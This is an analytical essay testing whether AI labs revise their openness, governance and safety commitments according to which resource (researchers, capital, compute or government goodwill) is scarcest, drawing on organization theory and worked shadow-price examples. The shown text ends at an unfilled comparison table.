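# How AI labs' public commitments change with the resource they lack most

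## The claim and how it can be tested

AI labs are the companies and research groups that train the largest AI models. Since the mid-2010s they have made public promises about how they will do this. Some have promised to publish their research, others to cap their investors' earnings, and most of the leading labs to test new models for dangerous abilities. They have also rewritten many of these promises. The best-known example is OpenAI, which said when it was founded in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware or training method. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) traces this change.

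Observers have attributed such reversals to greed, fear, rivalry and honest changes of mind. Another explanation is that an AI lab's public commitments favour whoever controls the resource the lab is shortest of, and that the lab revises them when a different resource becomes the scarcest. This idea is related to resource dependence theory, which holds that organizations yield to those who control what they cannot do without. The claim is about when commitments change and in which direction, so it is compatible with a founder being sincere when making a promise. A promise that stayed unchanged for years while depriving the lab of the resource it most needed would be evidence against the claim.

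### Labs, promises and resources

Most of the record comes from seven labs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with former colleagues. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for its Llama models. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. Mistral, a French lab, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, built their reputations on open weights, meaning they release a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

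A testable commitment is a public statement by a lab about what it will or will not do, specific enough that a later reader can tell whether the lab kept it. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify, and many formal pledges barely do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company with a zero may have acted without disclosing it. The paper also found that some of the commitments were underspecified, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken them.

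The commitments come in three kinds. Openness commitments cover what a lab shares with outsiders, such as papers, code or weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to sorting AI into "open" and "closed", because an AI system is a stack of components that different parties control. The labs' behaviour supports their objection. Google and OpenAI keep their main models proprietary but have also released open ones, Gemma and gpt-oss (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). Governance commitments determine who controls a lab and how much profit its owners may take. Safety commitments state which dangers a lab will look for and what it will do, or stop doing, if it finds them.

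As for the resources, there are four:

- Talent is the supply of researchers who can build frontier models. Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the technology of the start-up Character.AI and brought over its founders and core researchers, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).
- Capital is money, and Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions.
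- Compute is the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run the models.
- Regulatory goodwill is the willingness of governments to leave a lab free to operate, to buy from it and not to impose rules it dislikes.

Each resource has holders who can grant or withhold it: researchers, investors, cloud and chip suppliers, or governments. The same holder can control more than one resource. Amazon and Google, for example, have supplied Anthropic with both money and computing power. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) predicts that Anthropic's dependence on them for both will increasingly compete with its mission. If Anthropic made a concession to either firm, outsiders might be unable to tell whether it did so for money or for computing power.

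### What a scarce resource is worth

Usually one input runs out first and limits what an organization can do. Economists call this input the binding constraint. While it binds, more of any other input would not help. The shadow price of an input is how much more the organization could achieve with one extra unit of it. AIMMS (2018), a maker of optimization software, explains in its modelling guide that the shadow price is zero for an input that is not scarce.

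Take a lab in which every project needs 2 units of compute and 1 research team. With $C$ units of compute and $T$ teams it can run

$$P = \min\left(\frac{C}{2},\ T\right)$$

projects. With 100 units and 80 teams it runs 50 projects, and 30 teams have nothing to do. An extra unit of compute is worth half a project and an extra team is worth nothing. Then the lab doubles its compute to 200 units. It now runs 80 projects and has 40 units to spare, so an extra unit of compute is worth nothing, while an extra team is worth a whole project. The teams are the same teams as before. The switch came at 160 units, when the lab had exactly enough compute to keep all of them busy.

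Now suppose the lab is considering two promises. One is to publish all its research, which would lead 5 more teams to join. The other is to give a fifth of its compute to safety work that does not count among the projects.

| | 100 units, 80 teams | 200 units, 80 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with no promise | 50 | 80 |
| Value of one more unit of compute | half a project | nothing |
| Value of one more team | nothing | one project |
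| Effect of the publishing promise | none | 5 more projects |
| Effect of the compute promise | 10 fewer projects | none |

Publishing also sets the lab back, because rivals read the papers. Suppose this loses the lab 2 projects. The publishing promise then loses the lab 2 projects when compute is short and gains it 3 when researchers are short. The compute promise takes nothing from the lab's output when chips are plentiful and a fifth of it when they are not. A manager who cared only about the number of projects would be content to make either promise when researchers are short (the right-hand column) and would want to drop both when compute is short (the left-hand column), even if the manager's views on openness and safety stayed the same.

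If the lab makes both changes at once, even 200 units are too few. After it sets aside a fifth of its compute, the remaining 160 units are enough for 80 teams, which leaves the 5 newcomers with no machines to work on. AIMMS warns more generally that conclusions from shadow prices hold only for small changes made one at a time.

Managers commonly read a shadow price as the most they should pay for another unit of a resource. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* slightly corrects this reading by pointing out that the figure already includes some running costs, so it is the most they should pay on top of those costs. The main idea still applies to labs. When money can't secure a resource or isn't enough, a lab can promise the resource holder that it will act in a certain way, but it has no reason to keep doing so for an input it has in surplus.

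The example is simpler than any real lab, where several constraints can bind at once. AIMMS describes a factory that slices, fries and packs two kinds of potato chips. The slicer has 30 minutes to spare, so its shadow price is zero, but the fryer and the packing line are both fully used. An extra minute is worth $0.17 on the fryer and $0.33 on the packing line. A lab can similarly be short of both money and computer chips, so "the scarcest resource" has to mean the one whose shortage hurts most. That is harder to identify in a lab than in the factory, where every constraint is measured in minutes, because researchers and a government's favour have no common unit.

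The example's other simplification is that no number of researchers can make up for missing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, compute for experiments and compute for training among the possible bottlenecks, and notes that whether an input can become one depends on how complementary the inputs are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which a lab's ratio of compute to researchers rises when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are used in fixed proportions, as in the example, while a value above one means each input can largely replace the other.

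Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 2.58 using a model that counts raw compute. A second model, which counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest training runs, gave -0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. The evidence shows only that frontier research possibly needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions. If they can replace each other fairly easily, a weaker version of the scarcity claim still holds. The shadow price of a plentiful input falls without reaching zero, so promises should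 weaken gradually rather than flip as they do in the example.

### Four questions for each case

To judge any single promise, an investigator has to answer four questions, in this order:

1. Which resource was scarce when the lab made the promise?
2. What did the holder of that resource want?
3. What exactly did the lab promise?
4. What happened to the promise when the scarcity moved?

The order matters because the evidence of scarcity must not come from the promise itself. Development economists face the same difficulty when they ask what holds back growth in a poor country. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out a method for answering that question, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adapts it into four signals. When an input is the binding constraint, its price is high, output rises when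 more of it is available, people work to get around the shortage, and those who need little of it do better than those who need a lot.

All four also apply to labs. Harrison and colleagues report that by 2014 a top AI researcher could earn as much as a top quarterback prospect, which is a good sign that talent was scarce. A lab that designs its own chips may be trying to get around a shortage of compute. Santos and Hani add two cautions. Scarcity is relative, so a high price for one input proves little unless we also examine the others. Market prices also mislead where there is rationing or subsidy. For example, a low electricity tariff doesn't show that power is plentiful in a town with frequent blackouts. Regulatory goodwill has no market price, so a claimed shortage of it is hard to demonstrate.

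The best evidence of the holder's wishes is what people wrote in messages they did not expect to become public. In an early email, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Testing the claim also requires the promise's exact wording and date, including any escape clause that lets the lab set the promise aside under stated conditions, such as a rival's behaviour.

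It can be hard to establish what happened to a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked labs' safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what safeguards it then applies. xAI and Google DeepMind both changed theirs during the study without a change log or a rationale, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the labs had adapted their frameworks or weakened them. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. A published reason is useful evidence, but the lab chooses which reason to publish.

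Political scientists who trace causes within single cases classify evidence by how much it can prove. Mahoney distinguishes hoop tests, which can eliminate a hypothesis that fails them, from smoking-gun tests, which can confirm one that passes. Weaker evidence is called a straw in the wind. To pass the hoop test for the scarcity claim, a supposed case must show that the resource was already scarce or that the lab demonstrably expected it to be. Sutskever's email is close to a smoking gun for one promise at one lab. Most of the public record is straw-in-the-wind evidence.

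### What would count against the claim

In his lecture *Science*, Karl Popper (1957) was uneasy about theories that fitted everything. In Alfred Adler's psychology, feelings of inferiority explain both why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and why another gives his life to save the child. A careless theory of scarcity would have the same flaw. It could explain open models by labs' need for researchers and closed models by their need for investors, so nothing a lab did would count against it. Popper's remedy was to ask which outcomes a theory rules out.

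If the scarcity claim is right, a lab's commitments should not change before the shortage begins. If a lab stops publishing while researchers are still its scarcest input and it has money and chips to spare, something other than a shortage of money or chips caused the change. But managers sometimes act on shortages they expect. According to Harrison and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders concluded in March 2017 that a non-profit could not secure enough compute, and the company announced its new structure two years later. Such anticipation is a fair defence of the claim only if documents from the time show it.

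Promises that a lab keeps even though doing so depletes its scarcest resource also count against the claim. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* records that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models serve mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic lost regulatory goodwill as a result. If that was what it lacked most, the claim fails in this case. But if it was shorter of researchers who admire such refusals, the decision may have helped it attract them. Anyone can offer that second explanation afterwards, so the scarcest resource has to be identified first.

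The claim would also be weaker if labs with different shortages changed their commitments in the same way at the same time. Google designs its own chips, Meta can pay for AI out of advertising revenue, and Anthropic has had to find both money and compute outside. If all three loosened the same promise within a few months, a common cause would be the more likely explanation. Comparing labs with the same shortage wouldn't test this, because they would be expected to change together if the claim were true.

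### Rival explanations

The most credible alternative explanation is that labs revised their commitments because people learned more about the risks. Asked in 2023 why OpenAI had stopped sharing its research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that very powerful AI should not be open source. If new beliefs about risk drive the revisions, the revisions should follow new evidence of danger, and labs should make them even when doing so hurts them. But the concern about risk was older than OpenAI's change. The early email already said that openness would decrease as AI came closer, because someone unscrupulous might build an unsafe system from open work. The same email gives recruitment as the reason to share in the meantime, so it supports the scarcity account of why OpenAI shared its research at first and the risk account of why it stopped.

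Competition is another possible explanation, and OpenAI cited it alongside safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competitive pressure removes ethics teams' influence even when the teams formally remain. The pattern is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it because a documented controversy or internal dispute was one of the conditions for inclusion in the sample, and Frimpong coded the public documents alone. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows that this kind of selection can change a study's conclusions. She tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time her conclusions differed from the original study's. A test of the scarcity claim should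 likewise count promises that nobody revised, including unremarkable ones.

Competition is also hard to separate from scarcity, because rival labs bid up the price of researchers and chips. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) borrows a distinction from the political scientist Zaks between rival hypotheses that exclude each other and those that can both be true independently. When two hypotheses exclude each other, evidence for one is evidence against the other, but confirming one of two independent hypotheses does not test the other. Competition and scarcity look like the second kind, so showing that a lab was under competitive pressure does not establish whether it was short of chips.

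If labs instead copy the promises of respected rivals, and later their retreats from them, a lab should change its promises soon after a rival does and in similar words, whatever its own shortages. If promises depend on founders' characters, a promise should survive a change of shortage under the same leader and be at risk when that leader goes.

A more cynical explanation is that the promises were never sincere. Frimpong reviews literature on "ethics washing", which means adopting ethical language mainly for appearances. The worked example suggests a way to check, because a lab with 200 units of compute could hand over a fifth of it and lose nothing. A lab that fails to deliver even then probably never meant to. If a lab delivers when compute is plentiful but stops when chips run short, its behavior fits the scarcity claim.

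### The danger of hindsight

An honest researcher who runs only one statistical test can still find a pattern that is not there. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) gives the example of a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The effect might appear only among men or only among women, and the researcher could explain either result plausibly. Because the researcher would have run a different statistical test had the data come out differently, the reported probability of a chance result is too low.

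In studying AI labs, the analyst has leeway in choosing which resource to call scarce. Every lab always wants more researchers, money, chips and allies in government. Someone who already knows when a promise changed is likely to find that one of the four became scarcer in the preceding months.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Imagine 12 revised promises, none of which had anything to do with scarcity. The investigator settles in advance which resource was scarce in each case, and a change fits the claim by luck one time in three. The probability of 8 or more fits is

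$$\sum_{k=8}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{12-k}\approx 0.019,$$

or about 2%, so 8 fits would be impressive. Now let the investigator choose the scarce resource after seeing the change, and suppose that this raises the chance of a lucky fit to two in three. The probability of 8 or more is now about 63%. Eight is simply the average score. Even 11 or more out of 12 would turn up by luck about one time in twenty.

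Even a little freedom in choosing which resource to count makes a chance fit likely. If each resource has an independent one-in-three chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is 5 in 9 with two to choose from and 19 in 27, or about 70%, with three. The list of resources can also grow. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the advantages of having other companies standardize on Meta's software. He wanted adoption, which is not among the four resources. There may be a good case for counting it as a fifth, but adding it makes a chance fit more likely.

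The calculation also wrongly treats the 12 changes as independent. Labs hire each other's staff, buy from the same few suppliers and read each other's announcements, so the 12 changes may provide only a handful of separate pieces of evidence. A single case with a dated internal document in which someone identifies the shortage before the promise changes can be stronger evidence than several cases that are merely consistent with the claim.

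## What organization theory predicts

*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, is the founding book of resource dependence theory. It gave standard form to the idea that organizations yield to whoever supplies what they need. Two other theories from the late 1970s predict something different. Under one, organizations can hardly change their basic commitments, and under the other, they change what they do but leave the official policy alone. Comparing the three theories shows which observations would support the claim that labs' commitments change with their scarcest resource, and which would fit the other two theories just as well.

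### How dependence gives power

Pfeffer and Salancik treated an organization's environment as a set of other organizations with their own interests, whereas earlier researchers had mostly described it by general qualities such as turbulence. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) traces Pfeffer and Salancik's account of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. In this account, A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two organizations can have power over each other. For example, a cloud company that has staked its AI business on one lab depends on that lab, even as the lab depends on the company.

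A resource is critical if the organization could not keep working without it, which has little to do with its price. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but the office cannot open without it. Even so, the electricity company has little influence over the office if the law requires the company to serve everyone. Pfeffer and Salancik therefore also asked whether the holder of a resource can choose who gets it, and how many other sources there are.

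The imaginary lab has 200 units of compute, but its 80 research teams can use only 160, so the shadow price of compute is zero whoever supplies it. The lab's dependence on any one supplier still varies with its other sources. A cloud company that supplies all 200 units can stop every project, but if five companies supply 40 units each, any one of them can leave and the remaining 160 units will still keep every team busy.

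A shadow price is an imperfect guide to a supplier's power because it measures what one more unit of a resource would add, while the supplier's power depends on what the lab would lose if the supplier withdrew. A lab may therefore have good reason to keep pleasing a supplier after the shortage has ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

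An organization can simply comply with the holder's demands. But the demands of different holders conflict, and giving way to one limits what the organization can later do for another. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that no organization could survive by satisfying everyone completely. They described several other ways to cope:

- It can manage appearances by restricting information, hiding controversial actions or blaming them on others.
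- It can absorb the dependence by buying a supplier, or dilute it by diversifying.
- It can build ties through associations, alliances and joint ventures, or offer the resource holder a seat on its board, which gives the holder an interest in its survival.
- It can lobby for rules that suit it better.

*Resource Dependence Theory* (2009), a review of thirty years of research, covers five ways an organization can manage its dependence on outside resources, including mergers and political action. Another of the five is to replace the chief executive with someone better able to handle the most pressing problem.

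The theory allows a public promise to be either compliance or a way of managing appearances, so it is hard to refute using promises alone. But Pfeffer and Salancik also expected power inside an organization to go to the group that best handles its most important outside dependence. If a lab lacks compute, the people who negotiate with cloud and chip suppliers should gain seniority and influence. Appointments and reporting lines could therefore provide evidence of a shortage, independent of the promises.

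Pfeffer and Salancik held that social approval matters mainly when the party giving it also controls information or material resources. If they are right, a lab should care far more about the goodwill of a government that buys its models and can restrict their sale than about the goodwill of a critic who can do neither.

### The evidence for resource dependence

Scholars cite *The External Control of Organizations* much more often than they use it. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011. The citation was ceremonial in 1,442 of them (about 81%), and only 88 tested the book's arguments. Pfeffer himself complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. The tests mostly supported the theory. The main exception was its account of which firms share directors, which researchers disputed.

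Wry and colleagues report that firms tended to deepen ties with their existing suppliers when the whole industry faced the same constraint, but looked for new partners when the problem was theirs alone. If the same is true of AI labs, a worldwide chip shortage should push them closer to their existing suppliers, while a lab with a problem of its own should look for new ones. An industry-wide shortage should also leave a lab more deeply committed to one company, if its promises follow its suppliers' wishes.

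Drees and Heugens, in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, pooled 147 tests of the theory (157 in the published abstract). Dependent organizations were more likely to form alliances and joint ventures, share directors, merge, or bring production in-house. The average correlations with dependence ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. Suppose half of all firms depend heavily on a supplier and half form an alliance. A correlation of 0.08 would then mean that 54% of the dependent firms form one, against 46% of the others. At 0.17, the figures would be 58.5% and 41.5%.

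These effects are small, though Drees and Heugens point out that the main rival theories of organizations do about as well. A study would need nearly 800 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 at the usual significance level, so counting how often seven labs change their promises can't reveal an effect of that size. This is another reason to rely on documents that show why a particular lab acted. But few of the firms in those studies were as dependent as a lab that rents most of its computers from one company, and the effect may be larger for such a lab.

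The studies also measured deals and board seats, not public promises. Promises are easier to make and withdraw than mergers, so the tests offer only indirect support for the scarcity claim. They do suggest that a lab's freedom to make decisions depends on the kind of deal it makes. In the full statistical model, alliances and shared directors were associated with greater freedom, with coefficients of 0.21 and 0.19, while the coefficient for joint ventures and mergers was close to zero. Drees and Heugens attribute the difference to the lasting financial commitments that ownership involves. A deal in which a lab pays a cloud company partly in shares falls between an alliance and shared ownership, so the lab may not recover much freedom.

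### Needs that change with age

The closest published precedent for the scarcity claim is *Toward a descriptive stakeholder theory* (Jawahar and McLaughlin, 2001), which combines resource dependence with the idea that organizations have a life cycle. Stakeholders are the groups that can affect an organization or that it affects. Jawahar and McLaughlin argued that an organization has certain critical needs at each stage of its life, and that the stakeholders who can satisfy those needs matter more than the others. In their account, how the organization treats each group depends on that group's relative importance, which changes as the organization reaches a new stage and its needs change.

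A start-up needs money and a market, so it puts investors, lenders and customers first. An established company with steady income can afford to look after employees, suppliers and local communities as well. If it later declines, it again focuses on the groups that can keep it in business.

Jawahar and McLaughlin also drew on prospect theory, the psychological finding that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Neglecting a group of stakeholders is a gamble because it saves effort now but may cause trouble later. Managers are more willing to take that gamble when they fear for the company's survival than when they feel safe. If the same is true of AI labs, two labs with the same shortage could behave differently, and the one that believes it is falling behind its competitors would drop its promises to less useful groups sooner and more abruptly.

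Stage theories of business growth are weak on the timetable. *A Terminal Assessment of Stages Theory* (Levie and Lichtenstein, 2010) covers 104 such models published between 1962 and 2006. The models differ on what a stage is, how many there are and why a firm moves from one to the next. Most of the general ones have three, four or five stages, and some have as many as eleven. Researchers kept adding new models without settling on one.

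Stage models also did poorly in empirical tests. One study followed 93 high-technology ventures for ten years, and fewer than a third grew in a way that resembled the expected path. In another, every founder could say which of five stages the company was in, yet nearly 40% of the companies had not developed as the model predicted. An observer of AI labs can likewise easily recognize an "era of talent" or an "era of compute" in retrospect, even if the labs did not follow the predicted sequence.

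Levie and Lichtenstein also found that one influential life-cycle model was based on a truncated quotation. Its creators quoted the writer John Gardner as saying that organizations, like people and plants, have a youth and an old age, but left out his next remark, that the cycle of an organization "isn't even approximately predictable".

Firms do operate in recognizable states for a time and then move to others, in no fixed order. Levie and Lichtenstein proposed replacing stages with such "dynamic states". This does little damage to the scarcity claim, which requires only that needs change, not that they change in a set sequence. OpenAI sought researchers first and large amounts of capital later. DeepMind has had a rich parent since 2014, and Anthropic had to find money and computing power outside almost from the start. An investigator therefore can't infer what a lab lacks from its age and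 has to establish it separately each time.

### Whose claims managers notice

Even a powerful resource holder may have no reason to use its power. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) concluded that power alone cannot explain which stakeholders managers pay attention to. They added legitimacy, meaning that others accept the relationship or claim as proper, and urgency, meaning that the claim needs an answer soon. The more of these three attributes a stakeholder has, the more attention it gets. Managers' perceptions also matter, since a group can have power that managers haven't noticed.

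Urgency helps explain when promises change. A cloud supplier may hold great power over a lab for years without asking for anything, but its wishes become urgent when the supply contract comes up for renewal. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, labs should revise their promises around negotiations, funding rounds and official inquiries, and a shortage may exist for a long time before any promise changes. This makes the scarcity claim more realistic but also harder to disprove, since a large lab is nearly always in some urgent negotiation that could be used to explain a change. The investigator would therefore have to list the deadlines before looking at when the promises changed.

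Mitchell and colleagues also separate groups that have a claim on a company from groups that can influence it. This distinction applies to labs whose stated purpose is to benefit everyone, such as Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The people who are supposed to benefit therefore have a legitimate claim, but according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, the law on such companies gives stakeholders no right to sue. These people also have no chips or capital to withhold, so they need someone with power to press their claim.

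### Why changing the core is dangerous

All these versions of resource dependence theory assume that organizations can change course when their needs change. Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted this. Their 1977 paper started organizational ecology, which explains change in a population of organizations mainly by new ones forming and old ones failing. In 1984 they explained why the survivors change so little. Customers, staff and investors prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability requires stable routines, which are hard to change, so the organizations that survive tend to have a lot of structural inertia.

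Inertia is strongest in four features that Hannan and Freeman called the core: an organization's stated mission, its form of authority together with what it exchanges with its members, its basic technology, and its broad strategy for reaching customers. An organization that changes one of these loses some of the advantages of age, because people have to learn new roles and outsiders have to decide whether they still trust it. Its risk of failure therefore rises for a time, even if the new arrangement would suit it better in the long run. Changes to the core raised the risk of failure among American car makers from 1885 to 1981, which supports this prediction.

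If an established AI lab can't safely rewrite its basic promises, then, contrary to the scarcity claim, promises in the industry should change mainly when people found new labs. People unhappy with a lab's commitments would leave and start another one, and the old lab would keep its promises or fail.

Several departures from OpenAI fit the first half of this forecast, because the new labs made new promises. Anthropic's founders set up a company with a public commitment to safety and a different legal form from OpenAI's. Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which announced in 2025 that it would publish papers and code frequently, a promise OpenAI had largely given up.

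OpenAI is a problem for the second half. It added a profit-making arm to its charity, replaced most of its board after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, and later turned the profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation. All three were changes to its form of authority, yet it remained one of the leading labs. A share sale in February 2024 valued it at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

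However, one company's survival can't refute a claim about risk. If each of three changes had carried a 20% chance of destroying the company, it would still have survived all of them 51% of the time. It also came close to failing in the 2023 crisis, when employees threatened to leave together and outside investors considered valuing its shares at zero. A better test would compare the failure rates of all labs that changed their core and all labs that did not, but there are too few labs to do this.

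Organizational ecology is more useful for predicting which promises will change. Control of a lab is part of its core, while its policies on publishing papers or testing models may not be. The theory therefore predicts that labs will revise their openness and safety policies quite freely, but change their governance rarely and with difficulty. The scarcity claim instead predicts that a lab will change whichever promise keeps it from getting the scarce resource, even a promise about who controls the whole organization.

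Both theories may also be right, but about different stages of a lab's life. A founder has to make promises that attract whatever is scarce when the lab opens, and inertia could then preserve those promises. One could distinguish this from continuous adjustment by checking whether a lab's current promises better match the shortages of its founding year or those of today.

### Promises that stay on paper

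In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered another reason why formal commitments might stay the same. They argued that organizations adopt many rules and structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A school, for example, certifies its teachers and classifies its pupils with great care but seldom inspects what happens in the classroom. The formal rules bring it support and public money, but following them strictly would often interfere with teaching, so the school lets its practice depart from them. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It works as long as outsiders accept the formal structure in good faith and don't inspect the practice too closely.

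In a decoupled lab, a change in which resource is scarcest would not change the published policy. A team might lose its computers while the web page describing its work stayed up. So an unrevised promise is weak evidence against the scarcity claim until someone has checked what the lab did. The scores for the White House commitments can't show what the labs did, because they rest on what the companies disclosed.

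AI labs openly rewrite their policies, which counts against decoupling as a general explanation. A company that could ignore a policy without consequences would have no need to attract criticism by changing it. Whether a lab ignores a promise or amends it may depend on how precise the promise is. If a lab has promised to run a particular test before every release, employees and outside experts can notice that it skipped one, so the lab would need to amend the promise publicly. If it has promised to "invest in safety", almost any amount of spending will do, so the promise would stay in place and lose its effect.

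If so, a count of public reversals will make the labs with the most precise commitments look the least faithful, because a lab that never promised anything definite has nothing to retract.

### Employees and suppliers with shares

Unlike these theories, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, gives the change a moral direction. Hart and Zingales expect public companies to lose their social commitments over time, a process they call amoral drift, even though many shareholders would accept a lower return from a cleaner company. They reject Milton Friedman's argument that a company should pursue only profit, partly because avoiding harm is often cheaper than repairing it. For instance, leaving coal unburned is more efficient than cleaning the air afterwards.

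Hart and Zingales base their explanation on how responsible each shareholder feels. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder would gain $10 by selling and would pay $1,000 to prevent the pollution. If this shareholder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, they count the harm as only $1 and sell. Enough others reason the same way for the bidder to win. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty policy themselves to keep control. Many directors also believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales, that the law obliges them to maximize shareholders' profits, so they move toward such policies even when there is no bidder.

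The result changes when there are few owners. If five equal owners decide by majority, and four of them are each as likely to accept as to refuse, the fifth has a 3 in 8 chance of casting the deciding vote. That owner now weighs the same harm at $375, against a gain of $10, and refuses. The original theory therefore gives little reason to expect drift at a private start-up with a handful of shareholders.

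*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from this gap. Hart and Zingales had suggested protecting a company's mission by moving power from shareholders to the board, through provisions in its charter, shares with unequal votes, or a board that shareholders can't easily remove. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar. A charity's board, which answered to no shareholders, controlled OpenAI, and investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they had put in. Anthropic became a public benefit corporation and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special shares were to elect three of the company's five directors. The chapter argues that these structures protected the companies' missions against the wrong people.

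A start-up needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and those who supply them can ask for a lot. It has little cash, and banks don't like lending to companies with such uncertain prospects, so it pays with equity, a share in future profits. Employees on fixed salaries and suppliers awaiting repayment benefit from a stable company. Equity gives them a reason to favor risk, because they stand to gain far more if a risky project succeeds. Researchers who can find another job within weeks also have little to fear if it fails.

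The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders" because they want what shareholders want and also control something the company needs. An ordinary shareholder can vote, sue or sell, and a carefully written charter can limit the first two, but no charter can force researchers to stay or a cloud company to renew its contract. The labs protected the board from shareholders and then gave equity to essential suppliers of labour and compute, which gave those best able to push for profit a reason to do so.

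This would explain why OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them all jobs. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the directors, who had no shareholders to answer to and were far from daily operations, may have misjudged how much power the employees and Microsoft had. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the directors overlooked a stakeholder's power until its claim became urgent.

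The chapter casts equal doubt on Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's lawyers said that the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders could sue the trustees. Stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the business, but they have no obvious reason to sue trustees who allow something unsafe but profitable. The trustees serve one-year terms, and two of the original five had left without replacements when the chapter appeared. Short tenures give trustees less time to develop loyalty to a mission, which has helped some foundations keep companies committed to their purpose.

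The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the evidence that incentives decided the outcome in 2023 is weaker, and the chapter presents its account of those events as speculation. Employees might have supported Altman because they trusted him, or because the board had barely explained itself. Knowing whether staff with little equity signed the threat to resign as readily as staff with a lot would help separate these motives from money. Employees can also use their power in the other direction, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

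One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares after, say, three years if the company has met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But a board that has itself drifted could choose easy measures of safety, and an outside body such as Anthropic's trust might choose better ones. Timing is a harder problem, because some dangers could take decades to appear and few researchers would accept pay that arrives so late. The chapter also discusses securities that would make drift expensive for the owners. It ends with doubt that any company's internal rules are enough, and argues that citizens who think the dangers are serious should not leave them to private arrangements.

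The most important consequence for the scarcity claim is that the people who hold a scarce resource can change what they want while the resource stays scarce. A researcher paid only a salary may want to publish because publications help with the next job, while one with shares worth millions may prefer secrecy because it protects the company's value. A lab could therefore be short of researchers at two different times and make opposite promises to attract them. Predicting a lab's commitments requires knowing both which resource is scarce and how the lab pays for it.

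### The predictions compared

Suppose that a lab which was short of researchers becomes short of compute instead. The theories lead to the following expectations.

| Theory | What should happen to the lab's promises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
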